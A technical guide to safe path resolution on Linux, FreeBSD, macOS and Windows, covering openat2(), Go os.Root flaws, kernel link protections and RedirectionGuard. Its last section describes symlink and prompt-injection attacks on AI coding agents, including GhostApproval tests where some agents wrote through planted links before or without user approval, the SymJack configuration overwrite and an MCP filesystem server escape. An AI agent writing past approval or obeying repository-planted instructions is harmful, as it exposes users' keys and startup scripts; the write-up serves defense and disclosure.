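Linux developers modelled RESOLVE_BENEATH on FreeBSD's O_BENEATH flag, but avoided a bug that, according to the Linux man-pages, made O_BENEATH "effectively insecure". FreeBSD 13 replaced O_BENEATH with O_RESOLVE_BENEATH, which works like the Linux flag.

FreeBSD offers the same rule for some calls that don't open a file. FreeBSD (2020) added AT_RESOLVE_BENEATH to calls including fchmodat(), which changes a file's mode, and chflagsat(), which changes its flags. A program can confine the path in the call that makes the change, while a Linux program has to open the parent directory first. FreeBSD can also put a whole process in capability mode, where these calls refuse absolute paths and any ".." that leads outside the directory the program supplies.

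On macOS, open() accepts O_NOFOLLOW_ANY, which makes the call fail if any component of the path is a symlink. Like RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS on Linux, it doesn't block "..". It also rejects some ordinary absolute paths, including anything under /tmp, which is itself a symlink. The component walk works on both Linux and macOS.

### Libraries that do the walk

Go 1.24, released in 2025, introduced os.Root. A program opens a directory as a Root, then calls methods such as Open, Create and Remove with relative paths. According to Neil, the Unix version holds a descriptor for the directory and walks paths with the openat() family. It allows ".." and relative symlinks that stay inside the tree. Go 1.25 added more methods, including Chmod, Rename and RemoveAll.

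Go's os.Root type lets a path cross mount points, because ordinary users usually cannot create them. It is still vulnerable to races when Go code runs on Node.js, which lacks openat(). Paths that are long or contain ".." can make it much slower than ordinary file calls.

Researchers and developers have found several ways around the confinement:

| Flaw | How the operation escaped | What an attacker could reach |
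|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22873 | A name ended in "../". | The root's parent directory, but not the files in it |
| CVE-2026-27139 | A directory listing looked up each file's details by full path. | Details such as the size of files elsewhere |
| GO-2026-4864 | Someone replaced a file with a symlink while Chmod was running. | The mode of a file outside the root |
| CVE-2026-39822 | A symlink's name ended in a slash. | A directory outside the root |

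Neither *CVE-2025-22873* nor the trailing-slash flaw involves a race. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 as the first versions in their series to fix the trailing-slash flaw, so a program that uses os.Root should be built with at least Go 1.25.12 or, in the 1.26 series, at least 1.26.5.

The Chmod flaw arose because the Linux fchmodat system call silently ignores AT_SYMLINK_NOFOLLOW, the flag that is supposed to stop it following a link, according to OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026). Chmod checked for a link before making the call, which left a race. The repaired version uses fchmodat2(), which Linux added in version 6.6. On older kernels, according to Go's commit log, it opens the file with O_PATH and changes the mode through /proc/self/fd.

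Rust programmers can use cap-std, a version of the standard library in which file operations start from a directory handle. It follows links that stay within that directory. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for cap-std in cargo* lists one advisory, for a low-severity flaw that affects only Windows. Windows treats names such as COM1 as devices, and cap-std blocked those but missed spellings with a superscript digit, such as "COM¹". CIRCL's *GHSA-hxf5-99xg-86hw* gives 3.4.1 as the fixed version.

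Sarai's libpathrs is a Rust library for Linux that C, Go and Python programs can also use. It resolves a path inside a root and returns an O_PATH handle, which the program reopens for reading or writing. libpathrs' *pathrs 0.2.5* lists Linux 6.8 as the oldest kernel with all the features the library uses for hardening. Of the three, libpathrs suits a container runtime best, because it can treat an image as a complete root file system. For an ordinary Go or Rust program that works in one directory, os.Root or cap-std is simpler.

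### Operations that still take a name

A safe walk protects only the operations that start from its result. Naeem and Henry bypassed earlier fixes in chrony and rpm through paths that the fixed programs still resolved by name. CIRCL (2026) lists a similar flaw in libcap, a library that attaches individual root powers to executable files. Its cap_set_file() function took a path, so someone who could write to a parent directory could redirect those powers to their own program.

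Because unlinkat() still looks up the final name, Ann may put another entry under that name after a program checks the file and before it makes the call. The call can remove only an entry in that directory, so she cannot redirect it to /etc, but the program cannot be certain that it deleted the file it checked.

Creating a directory leaves a different gap. For a regular file, open() can create the file and return its descriptor in one step, but mkdirat() returns no descriptor. The program has to open the new directory by name, and someone may have replaced it by then. In a kernel mailing-list discussion that included Brauner (2026), Jori Koolstra proposed closing this gap by letting open() accept O_CREAT and O_DIRECTORY together.

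Christoph Hellwig objected that some older kernels accept the same two flags but do something different, so a program could not tell whether the new behaviour was available. NeilBrown (2026) suggested adding a flag that makes openat2() reject combinations it doesn't recognize. The patch was still under review on 23 August 2026, according to syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026). Until Linux offers such a call, a program can create the directory inside a staging directory that only root can enter, open it there, set its owner and mode, and move it into place with renameat().

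### Mounting through descriptors

The traditional mount() call takes a source path and a destination path. It has no equivalent of RESOLVE_BENEATH, so the kernel resolves both paths again even if the program has already checked them. In CVE-2025-23359, which Naeem and Henry reproduced, an NVIDIA tool checked a library file before mounting it in a container. An attacker could replace the file just before mount() and make a host file visible inside the container.

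Linux 5.2 introduced calls that accept descriptors instead. To make part of the file system visible at a second place, which Linux calls a bind mount, a program can do the following:

1. Open the source and the destination with openat2() and O_PATH, using the rules that suit each path.
2. Call open_tree() on the source descriptor with an empty path and the flags AT_EMPTY_PATH and OPEN_TREE_CLONE. The kernel returns a descriptor for a copy of the mount that is not yet attached anywhere.
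3. Call move_mount() with that descriptor and the destination descriptor. The flags MOVE_MOUNT_F_EMPTY_PATH and MOVE_MOUNT_T_EMPTY_PATH tell the kernel to use the two objects themselves.

Once the program has opened both ends, Ann can rename or exchange the original names without changing what it mounts or where.

Some programs keep using mount() but give it a path such as /proc/self/fd/7, where 7 is the descriptor of the checked directory. The container runtime crun does this. However, /proc/self/fd/7 is still a path, with three limitations:

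- The program must not add an unchecked component. In /proc/self/fd/7/logs, the kernel looks up "logs" by name, and Ann can replace it.
- /proc must be present. A program running in a minimal container or after a chroot() may not have it.
- /proc must be genuine. A process that works inside a container's file system may meet a /proc that the container has altered.

Checkmarx's *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following* describes CVE-2025-52881, in which a container could trick runc into writing to the wrong files in /proc. filepath-securejoin now uses openat2() to guard against a false /proc, and fsopen() and open_tree() give privileged programs further protection.

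Linux 7.2's O_EMPTYPATH flag lets a program reopen an O_PATH descriptor without using /proc. Some sandboxes may have relied on leaving /proc out of a container to stop a process from reopening such a descriptor for reading and writing, but according to the kernel commit text, this no longer works. The kernel still checks the file's permissions, but a trusted process that passes Ann an O_PATH descriptor can't safely assume that she will never be able to open the file with it.

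### Deleting a directory tree

A recursive operation has to apply the walk to every directory it enters. To delete an entry called "name" from a directory whose descriptor is P, the program does this:

1. Open "name" relative to P with O_RDONLY, O_DIRECTORY and O_NOFOLLOW.
2. If the call fails because the entry is a symlink or not a directory, delete the entry with unlinkat() and return.
3. If the call succeeds, list the directory through its new descriptor, D.
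4. Apply the procedure to each entry except "." and "..", with D in place of P.
5. Close D and remove the empty directory by calling unlinkat() on P and "name" with the flag AT_REMOVEDIR.

The program that cleans /tmp can use this method to avoid deleting /etc/passwd:

| Step | Trusted process (cleaning program, runs as root) | Less trusted party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Creates the directory /tmp/etc with a file called passwd in it. |
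| 2 | Opens "etc" relative to its descriptor for /tmp. | |
| 3 | Lists the directory through the new descriptor and finds "passwd". | |
| 4 | | Renames /tmp/etc to /tmp/x and puts a symlink to /etc at /tmp/etc. |
| 5 | Deletes "passwd" relative to the descriptor from step 2. This removes the attacker's own file. | |
| 6 | Tries to remove "etc" from /tmp as a directory. The call fails because the name now belongs to a symlink. | |

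The program can report the error or run the procedure on "etc" again, which would delete the symlink. If the attacker keeps adding files, step 5 of the procedure will fail because the directory is not empty, so the program needs to limit the number of attempts.

Every lookup has to start from D, including calls that only collect information. In the os.Root listing flaw, the program opened a directory safely but then called lstat() on the full path of each file. Mui (2026), who submitted the fix, describes an attacker replacing the directory with a symlink after the program has listed it. According to the oss-sec security mailing list, this exposed only information about files outside the directory, and the repaired version uses fstatat(). The same mistake in a program that deletes files could delete those outside files.

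The program should return to a parent through the descriptor it already holds, never through "..". This requires one open descriptor per level, so an attacker can make the program run out of descriptors by creating a very deep tree. A depth limit makes the program fail cleanly on such a tree.

Moving the whole tree into a directory that only root can enter, before deleting it, makes interference harder. The procedure is still needed, because a process that already has one of the subdirectories open can rename entries inside it.

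The program must also decide whether to cross mount points. A bind mount inside the tree may lead to files that the program should keep, and O_NOFOLLOW doesn't detect it. If the program opens each directory with openat2() and RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, the kernel refuses to cross a mount point. Comparing device numbers detects other file systems but misses a bind mount from the same file system.

A program that changes ownership recursively uses the same walk and calls fchown() on each opened file. Because the walk doesn't detect hard links, the program should change only files that belong to the expected account.

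### Copying a directory tree

When root copies a tree for Ann, she may be able to change the source, the destination or both. Building the copy in a private staging directory removes the destination from her control until the copy is complete:

1. Open the source directory with the component walk or openat2(). Create the top directory of the copy in the staging area and open it.
2. List the source through its descriptor. Find each entry's type with O_PATH, O_NOFOLLOW and fstat(), then reopen regular files and directories through the descriptor that identified them.
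3. For a regular file, create the new file with O_CREAT and O_EXCL and copy the contents from one descriptor to the other.
4. For a directory, call mkdirat() in the staging area, open the result and repeat from step 2.
5. For a symlink, read its target with readlinkat() and create a new link with symlinkat(). Don't open the target. Skip devices and FIFOs unless the task requires them.
6. Set owners and modes through the new descriptors after copying the contents. Finally, move the completed tree to its destination with renameat().

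A hard link in the source can still expose a protected file. If Ann has linked to /etc/shadow and root copies the tree, she could get a readable copy of the password hashes. The copying program should refuse files with an unexpected owner or read the source with Ann's permissions.

Copying a file's mode without its owner can also be dangerous. If Ann's program has the setuid bit and root owns the new copy, running the copy gives her root's authority. The copying program should clear the setuid and setgid bits unless it has a specific reason to keep them.

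On a case-insensitive destination, where "Foo" and "foo" are the same name, O_EXCL and mkdirat() report the collision. The program should stop there, because merging the two entries or deleting the earlier one would recreate the conditions for the Git attack.

The copy may contain symlinks that lead outside it. They did no harm while the program copied them as links, but any trusted process that later works in the new tree has to resolve paths as carefully as the program did. Ann can also edit source files during the copying, so the copy may combine different versions of her data.

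### Matching the task to the call

Each "parent descriptor" in the table comes from the component walk or openat2().

| Task | Calls to use |
|---|---|
| Open a file below a directory and allow links that stay inside | openat2() with RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS |
| Open a file below a directory and allow no links | openat2() with RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS |
| Open a file in a container image | openat2() with RESOLVE_IN_ROOT and RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS |
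| Open a file on a system without openat2() | openat() for one component at a time, with O_NOFOLLOW, and O_DIRECTORY for ancestors |
| Create a file | openat() on the parent descriptor with O_CREAT and O_EXCL |
| Replace a file | renameat() from a private staging directory to the parent descriptor |
| Delete a file or a link | unlinkat() on the parent descriptor |
| Change an existing file's owner or mode | fchown() or fchmod() on a descriptor, after checking the file's type and owner |
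| Create a directory and set its owner | mkdirat(), openat() and fchown() in a staging directory, then renameat() |
| Make a bind mount | open_tree() and move_mount() with descriptors for both ends |
| Reopen an O_PATH descriptor | openat() with O_EMPTYPATH on Linux 7.2 or later, otherwise /proc/self/fd on a trusted /proc |
| Delete a tree | openat() and unlinkat() from each directory's descriptor, with openat2() and RESOLVE_NO_XDEV to avoid mount points |
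| Copy a tree | Descriptor-based reads from the source, new files in a staging directory, then one renameat() |

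## Setting the kernel's link protections and knowing what they miss

Administrators often can't rewrite a vulnerable program, but they can make the kernel refuse some of the operations that an attacker would redirect. Linux has four settings for this in /proc/sys/fs. They stop most planted links in /tmp and similar directories, but do much less elsewhere, and very little in a project directory where every process runs as the same user.

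### What each setting refuses

The table is based on the Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* and the Linux 6.19 source code. A value of 0 turns a setting off.

| Setting | What the kernel refuses at 1 | What 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| protected_symlinks | Following a symlink in the final component of a path, if its directory is sticky and writable by everyone. The kernel makes an exception if the link's owner matches the process's user or the directory's owner. | (no such value) |
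| protected_hardlinks | Creating a hard link to a file that the user doesn't own. The kernel makes an exception for a regular file that the user can both read and write, unless it is a setuid program or an executable setgid one. | (no such value) |
| protected_fifos | Opening an existing FIFO with O_CREAT, if its directory is sticky and writable by everyone. The exceptions are the same as for symlinks. | The same rule in sticky directories that only a group can write to |
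| protected_regular | Opening an existing regular file with O_CREAT, under the same conditions. | The same rule in sticky directories that only a group can write to |

Root is normally exempt from permission checks, but the rules for symlinks, FIFOs and regular files deliberately apply to root too, because the vulnerable process usually runs as root. The symlink rule also applies to calls other than open(). In the attack on the Enlightened Sound Daemon, for example, it would block the chmod() call that followed another user's link in /tmp.

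The hard link rule applies in every directory. As Ubuntu's *File handling* explains, a user could otherwise create a hard link to /etc/shadow in their home directory if it is on the same partition as /etc. The rule also restricts links to setuid programs, because a user could otherwise keep a vulnerable version after an administrator upgrades it. The upgrade usually creates a new inode, but a hard link made earlier would still point to the old one, which keeps its setuid bit.

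The last two settings stop a program from writing into a planted file or FIFO when it expects to create a new file but doesn't use O_EXCL.

### One file name in /tmp

Suppose a nightly job running as root writes to /tmp/report, opening it with O_CREAT but not O_EXCL. Root owns /tmp, which is sticky and world-writable (mode 1777). All four settings are at 1, and /tmp is on the same file system as /etc. Ann and Ben are ordinary users.

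| Entry at /tmp/report | Directory's owner | Entry's owner | Process runs as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symlink to /etc/passwd | root | Ann | root | open() fails with EACCES |
| Symlink to a public file | root | Ann | Ben | open() fails with EACCES |
| Symlink to a public file | root | Ann | Ann | The kernel follows the link, because Ann owns it |
| Symlink to a public file | root | root | Ben | The kernel follows the link, because the directory's owner made it |
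| Hard link to /etc/shadow, which Ann tries to create | root | root | Ann | linkat() fails with EPERM, so the link never exists |
| FIFO | root | Ann | root | open() fails with EACCES |
| Regular file | root | Ann | root | open() fails with EACCES |
| Regular file left by the previous night's job | root | root | root | open() succeeds |

Ann can no longer redirect the job, but she can still put any of these entries there first to stop it from writing its report.

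These protections can cause errors that look like bugs. On an Arch Linux mailing list, a user reported that they could read a file through their own symlink in /tmp, but root got a "permission denied" error. In Debian's *dpkg behavior when following symlinks* (2019), a developer couldn't explain why a package tool's test failed only in /tmp. Someone replied that protected_symlinks was the cause, and that a package tool shouldn't be writing to such a directory anyway.

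### How the rules reached the kernel

The link rules come from Openwall and grsecurity, two sets of security patches that users had to add to the kernel themselves. The Linux kernel commit that finally adopted them traces the discussion back to August 1996. Kees Cook, who wrote that version, listed the objections it had met over the years:

- **It violates POSIX.** Cook replied that the standard's authors hadn't considered this situation, and that following it wasn't worth the loss of security. The hard link rule doesn't violate POSIX at all.
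- **It might break unknown programs.** Cook replied that such programs would be easy to find and fix, unlike programs with hidden races. Nobody had yet found one that relied on the old behaviour of symlinks.
- **Programs should use mkstemp() or O_EXCL.** Cook agreed, but pointed out that people keep writing new software with the same mistake.

Developers also disagreed about whether the code belonged in an optional security module or in the core file system code. Solar Designer, the developer behind the Openwall patches, considered the rules a priority and, in *link & FIFO hardening* (2011), asked about their progress. At the time, they were part of a proposed module called Yama.

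Linux 3.6 added the rules to its core code, with both settings on by default. Kees Cook wrote in *Link restrictions released in Linux 3.6* (2012) that "an entire class of vulnerability just goes away". Ubuntu had already used the rules for a year and a half with little disruption, although the hard link rule broke some versions of "at", a program that runs commands at a chosen time.

Other programs broke as well. Within days, a user reported a problem with symlinks in a directory that everyone could write to. Cook suggested changing the links' owner or turning the setting off. Cox (2012) replied in *Linux 3.6* that the setting should be off by default as soon as possible.

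Later that month, the developer of AFD, a file distribution program from the German weather service, reported that the hard link rule had broken it. Torvalds (2012) then turned both settings off by default in *VFS: don't do protected {sym,hard}links by default*. He called the breakage rare but "unacceptable", and left distributions to turn the settings on during startup. A week later, Hutchings (2012) reversed the change for Debian's kernel in *fs: Enable link security restrictions by default*.

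Openwall also had a rule for FIFOs that the main kernel still lacked in 2017. Solar Designer (2017), in *symlink/hardlink/FIFO restrictions*, saw a mixed case for adding it. A planted FIFO made an attack simple and reliable because the attacker didn't have to win a race. But an attacker could often do the same with a regular file, so Solar Designer suggested restricting those too.

Salvatore Mesoraca wrote the patch, which became part of Linux 4.19 in 2018. *namei: allow restricted O_CREAT of FIFOs and regular files* lists eight older vulnerabilities that the patch could have prevented. Mesoraca warns that the list is incomplete because reports often didn't mention this kind of attack.

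### Current defaults

All four settings are still off by default in the kernel source code, so a machine's values depend on its distribution. Many distributions use systemd to start the system and its services, and in version 259 its *50-default.conf* file sets all four to 1. According to *Enable regular file and FIFO protection* (Werkmeister, 2019), systemd has turned on the link settings since version 199 and the other two since version 241.

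| Distribution | Symlinks and hard links | FIFOs and regular files |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | On, through a change to the kernel | On, but the value has varied |
| Ubuntu | On, through the kernel | On, through the kernel and a settings file |
| Fedora, openSUSE and NixOS | On in 2021 | 1 if the distribution keeps systemd's defaults |

The last row relies on Famulari (2021), who listed these distributions when proposing the link settings for the Guix distribution. According to Ubuntu's bug tracker, Ubuntu removed the FIFO and regular-file settings from its systemd package in 2019, but its table of security features lists both as enabled.

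In Debian's *Kernel parameters protecting fifos and regular files* (2020), a maintainer planned to set protected_fifos and protected_regular to 1, but Debian 11 set protected_regular to 2. Hutchings's *Add linux-sysctl-defaults package for sysctl default configuration* (2024) proposed a package that imports systemd's values, which are 1 for both parameters.

With this much variation, it is best to read the values from the running kernel:

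```
sysctl fs.protected_symlinks fs.protected_hardlinks \
       fs.protected_fifos fs.protected_regular
```

The kernel keeps only one value for each setting, so containers share the host's. To change them, an administrator can put these lines in a file in /etc/sysctl.d:

```
fs.protected_symlinks = 1
fs.protected_hardlinks = 1
fs.protected_fifos = 2
fs.protected_regular = 2
```

The value 2 is stricter and can break shared group directories, so it needs testing first. Feuchtinger (2021), in *default kernel setting protected_regular=2 breaks file system access*, describes how hard the cause of such a failure can be to find. After an upgrade to Debian 11, writing to some files failed even though their permissions allowed it. He suggested that a user would check the permissions, extended attributes, logs, AppArmor and the release notes, and find nothing.

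Turning the setting off in /etc/sysctl.conf didn't work either, because the system loaded a packaged file called protect-links.conf afterwards. Creating a file with the same name in /etc/sysctl.d fixed this. Another Debian user defended the default, arguing that people who want an insecure configuration should have to choose it explicitly. Current kernels record these refusals in the audit log if auditing is on, which can help with diagnosis.

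### Where the rules don't apply

The rules for symlinks, FIFOs and regular files depend on the mode of the directory that contains the entry:

| Directory mode | Does the symlink rule apply? | Do the FIFO and regular-file rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1777: sticky, everyone can write | Yes | Yes |
| 1775: sticky, owner and group can write | No | Only at 2 |
| 0777: not sticky, everyone can write | No | No |
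| 0775: not sticky, owner and group can write | No | No |
| 0755: only the owner can write | No | No |

The settings therefore don't protect a root process that works in a user's home directory, as userdel does, or in a service account's directory, as in the chrony attack. Removing the sticky bit from a directory like /tmp also removes the protection there.

The exception for the directory's owner creates another gap. Suppose Ann creates /tmp/shared and gives it mode 1777, the same as /tmp. She owns both the directory and any link she puts there, so the kernel will let root follow her links.

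Ann doesn't need the unusual mode. If root writes to /tmp/job/report and Ann has created /tmp/job as an ordinary directory, a symlink at "report" is in a directory that isn't sticky, so the kernel follows it.

A symlink at "job" works too, because the kernel applies the rule only to the final component. Solar Designer noticed this difference from the Openwall patches in 2017 and confirmed it with a test in /tmp. The program that cleans /tmp is still vulnerable with protected_symlinks on, because the attacker's link is at an earlier component of the path, "etc".

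Solar Designer decided this limit was acceptable because an attacker who could put a link at "job" could usually put an ordinary directory there instead. Cook agreed that protecting such directories would need very different rules. He recalled that Al Viro, who reviewed the patch, had asked for the limit.

An attacker can also redirect a program without using a link. Suppose a root program checks the settings in /tmp/job/config and later reads them again by name. Ann, who owns "job", can swap it with another of her directories between the two steps, and the program will use settings that it never checked. The link rules don't block this, because both directories are real and the files in them can be ordinary ones. The regular-file rule doesn't block it either, because the program opens the file without O_CREAT and "job" isn't sticky.

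The kernel applies the hard link rule when someone creates a link, so turning it on doesn't remove existing links. The rule also lets Ann link to someone else's file if she can read and write it. Solar Designer (2017) argues in *hard link restrictions* that even these links can be risky, and gives the example of cron, a scheduling program that acts on files in a particular directory. A hard link can put another user's file in that directory without changing its owner. Cron refuses files with extra write permissions, but another service might trust a file simply because root owns it.

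### When everything runs as one user

Suppose a developer called Dev keeps a project in /home/dev/project, with mode 0755. Dev's editor, the project's build scripts and an AI agent all run under Dev's user ID. If a build script plants something in the project, the rules have these effects:

| What the build script creates | What the kernel does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A symlink to Dev's SSH settings | Lets the editor follow it | The directory isn't sticky, and Dev owns the directory, the link and the process |
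| A hard link to the same file | Allows the link | Dev owns the file |
| A FIFO or regular file where the editor expects to create a new file | Lets the editor open it | The directory isn't sticky, and Dev owns everything |
| A hard link to /etc/shadow | Refuses to create it | Root owns the file and Dev can't read or write it |

The link protections help only in the last row, where the editor couldn't have opened /etc/shadow anyway. Changing the project directory's mode to 1777 wouldn't change the other rows, because the owners would still match.

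This matters if the processes have different authority despite sharing a user ID. For example, a sandbox might stop the build script from writing outside the project, while the editor can write to any of Dev's files. The script can then use a symlink to make the editor write outside the project, and the kernel allows it because the same user owns the link and follows it. The editor has to prevent this itself, for instance by opening files with openat2().

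Running the build script under another user ID would let ordinary permissions protect Dev's files from the script, but it wouldn't make the symlink rule apply. If the script could still write to the project through a shared group, the directory would have a mode such as 0775, and the editor would follow the script's links as before.

### Private /tmp directories and mounts that refuse symlinks

A process with a private /tmp doesn't use the shared directory. Linux can give a process its own view of the file system, called a mount namespace, in which /tmp is a directory that other users can't reach. In systemd, an administrator can set this up for a service by adding PrivateTmp=yes to its configuration. Anything Ann puts in the ordinary /tmp then won't appear in the service's /tmp.

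A private /tmp breaks programs that use /tmp to exchange files, and it leaves every other shared directory unchanged. Giving each user a private /tmp protects less than giving one to each service, because a setuid program that Ann starts uses her /tmp, where she can still plant links. Root also has to prepare the private directories, and the Linux-PAM flaw showed that this step can be open to a race.

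The nosymfollow mount option, available since Linux 5.10, stops the kernel from following any symlink on that mount. According to the Linux kernel code, it applies to every component of a path, regardless of who owns the link or the directory. Users can still create symlinks and see where they point. The option suits a volume for uploads or data better than a source tree, where legitimate links are common.

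The nosymfollow option applies to a mount rather than to the files in it, so an administrator can bind-mount the same directory at a second path and set the option only there. A backup program could then use the second path while users continue to follow symlinks through the first.

The table compares the measures for a service running as root. The second column assumes all four kernel settings are set to 1, and the third assumes only the service can reach its private /tmp.

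| Attack by an ordinary user | Kernel settings | Private /tmp | nosymfollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symlink at a fixed name in /tmp | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Symlink in /tmp that replaces an ancestor | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| New hard link in /tmp to a protected file | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Exchange of two ordinary directories in /tmp | Not blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
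| Symlink in the user's home directory | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked if /home uses the option |

### Trying to detect races in the kernel

RaceGuard, the kernel modification by Cowan and colleagues, took another approach. It tried to recognize an attack from the order of a program's system calls:

1. A program calls stat(), lstat() or access() on a name and finds that no such file exists. The kernel saves the full path in a small cache for that process.
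2. The program tries to create the file. If the name is still free, the call succeeds and the kernel removes the path from the cache.
3. If something now exists at that name, the kernel assumes that an attacker put it there and stops the program.

For a name in the cache, RaceGuard looked up the path twice, once following symlinks and once not, so it could also detect a link to a missing file. It stopped all four attacks that Cowan and colleagues had carried out with their modified mktemp().

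The early versions also raised false alarms, because the Mozilla browser reused temporary file names and the version-control program CVS looked for the same file name in several directories. Cowan and colleagues fixed these problems by removing each name once its file was created and by storing full paths.

RaceGuard's designers chose to miss some attacks rather than stop legitimate programs. The cache held only seven names per process, and a shell could fill it by looking for a command in several directories. A shell script that checked for a file, ran another program and then created the file got no protection. RaceGuard also didn't cover attacks that replaced an existing file, such as the one on binmail.

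Cai, Gui and Johnson argued in 2009 that this kind of problem affects every kernel race detector. They used their slow-lookup attack to defeat another detector, which Tsyrklevich and Yee had published in 2003. They concluded that a detector without a model of the program it protects will protect it imperfectly.

The kernel can detect which calls a program makes but not why it makes them. Suppose a log viewer calls lstat() on a log file, another program replaces the file, and the viewer then opens the new one, as it should. Binmail makes the same two calls, but there a replacement between them is an attack. Blocking the open whenever the file has been replaced would protect binmail but break the viewer. To tell the two cases apart, the kernel would need information about which results each program relies on, and for how long.

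With protected_symlinks set, the kernel avoids this problem by comparing the owners when it reaches the link, whatever the program did earlier, rather than trying to detect a race. This makes the rule predictable, but it also makes the kernel refuse some harmless links and follow some dangerous ones.

### Redirection on Windows

Windows has similar attacks, but they usually involve a junction, a link from one folder to another. Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) gives the example of a service that runs with full system privileges and deletes everything in C:\MyService. If an ordinary user replaces that folder with a junction to C:\Windows\System32, the service deletes system files instead.

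Microsoft had already restricted the other kinds of link. To create a hard link, a user needs permission to change the target's attributes, which resembles the Linux rule. Creating a symlink requires administrator rights or developer mode. Standard users could still create junctions to any folder, and according to Unit 42, these became attackers' preferred method.

RedirectionGuard, a protection in Windows 11, records whether an administrator created or last changed each junction, and keeps this record where only administrators can change it. A process that has turned on the protection refuses to follow a junction that a non-administrator created. Microsoft considered requiring write access to a junction's target instead, but this would have broken too many legitimate uses.

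Of the 42 path-redirection vulnerabilities that Microsoft assigned CVE numbers in 2024, 32 relied on junctions created by the attacker. RedirectionGuard doesn't cover the other 10, in which the attacker controlled the full path, could use ".." to leave the intended folder, or exploited a service that was acting under the attacker's own identity. It also treats junctions that predate it, and so have no record, as trusted.

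Unlike the Linux rule, RedirectionGuard doesn't depend on the folder's permissions and makes no exception for a process run by the link's creator. By these rules, an editor that turned it on would refuse to follow a junction planted by a build script, even if both ran as the same standard user. It would also refuse to follow junctions the user had created for good reasons.

To avoid such problems, Microsoft made the protection optional for each process. A developer can run it in audit mode first, which only logs what it would have blocked. Microsoft first enabled it in services that had a history of these flaws, including the Windows installer. Microsoft also used RedirectionGuard to fix CVE-2025-21420 in the Disk Cleanup tool, according to Kolsek (2025), in *Micropatches Released for Windows Disk Cleanup Tool Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability (CVE-2025-21420)*. A service from another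 company has the protection only if its developers have turned it on, so an administrator needs to check each process. The Get-NtProcessMitigations command in James Forshaw's NtObjectManager module for PowerShell shows whether the protection is active.

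## Handling links already present in an AI agent's workspace

An AI coding agent uses a language model to read files, change them and run commands for a programmer. It has the same problem as Dev's editor. The agent works in a workspace, the directory tree that holds the project, and usually edits files through a file tool, a function built into the agent. This tool may run with all of Dev's rights even when a sandbox confines the agent's shell commands. If a name in the workspace is a symlink, the tool can follow it to any file that Dev can change.

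An attacker can often place a symlink in the workspace before the agent starts, and so doesn't have to win a race. Git stores symlinks in repositories and normally recreates them when someone clones one, and archives can contain them too. A repository can include a symlink with a harmless name and a README with setup instructions that involve editing it. If a user tells the agent to follow those instructions, the agent edits the link's target with the user's rights.

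A program running in the workspace can also create a malicious link. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sandbox let processes create links to locations outside the workspace. Claude Code's own process, which ran outside the sandbox, later followed such a link when writing.

The kernel's link protections don't help, because Git creates the links under Dev's user ID in a directory that isn't sticky. The file tool could call openat2() with RESOLVE_BENEATH to refuse every link that leads outside the workspace, but this would break the links some developers keep to shared data or settings elsewhere. An approval prompt lets the user decide case by case, provided it shows which file the agent is about to change.

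### What six agents showed the user

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, tested six coding agents on this kind of repository. A link called project_settings.json pointed to a sensitive file in the user's home directory, such as the list of keys accepted for SSH login or a script that the shell runs at startup. All six agents could end up writing to that file.

| Product | What the user saw | When the agent wrote | What happened by July 2026 |
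|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | After approval | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions warn about the target |
| Cursor | A proposed edit that named the link | After approval | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | After approval | Google released a fix on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option | Before the user could decide | Amazon released a fix on 27 May |
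| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Its maker acknowledged the report but gave no further update |
| Augment | Nothing | Without asking | Its maker acknowledged the report but gave no further update |

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user before changing the file, but their prompts showed the wrong file. Resolving the link first and showing its target in the prompt fixes this. That would not have been enough for Amazon Q or Windsurf, which changed the file before the user could respond. Undoing the change restores the old contents, but by then an attacker may have logged in with a newly added SSH key, or a new shell may have run the altered script.

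In some tests, Claude Code's reasoning called the file "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the confirmation prompt named only project_settings.json. Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link, but the agent wrote through it anyway. An agent program shouldn't rely on the model to identify links, because the model may miss them or follow instructions hidden in the repository. The program can get a link's target from the operating system instead.

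AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the Amazon Q flaw, CVE-2026-12958, as missing symlink validation. AWS offers no workaround, so users need version 1.69.0 or later of the language server that the Amazon Q plugins share.

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) describes a related attack on command-line agents from six companies, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A repository contains instructions to run a shell command that seems to copy a video, but a link at the destination makes the copy overwrite the agent's own configuration. The file tool's path checks never run, and the new configuration starts the attacker's program when the user restarts the agent.

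### Checks that failed when an error occurred

Some programs did resolve links before using them, but mishandled errors. One was Anthropic's reference filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to tools and data. The server gives a model access to files in directories that the user chooses. Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, explains how its check went wrong:

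1. The server resolved the requested path and compared the result with the permitted directories.
2. If a link led outside them, the code raised an "access denied" error.
3. The same function caught that error and treated it as if the file didn't exist yet.
4. For a new file, the function checked only the parent directory. It used the directory containing the link, which was permitted, and returned the original path.

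The server then followed the link it had just rejected (CVE-2025-53109). Beber also found that the server compared paths by their opening characters, so /srv/projects-old would pass as part of /srv/projects (CVE-2025-53110).

Beber reported both on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) advises users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1. Under the older numbering, GitLab lists 0.6.3 as fixed and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4, so 2025.7.1 is the safer choice.

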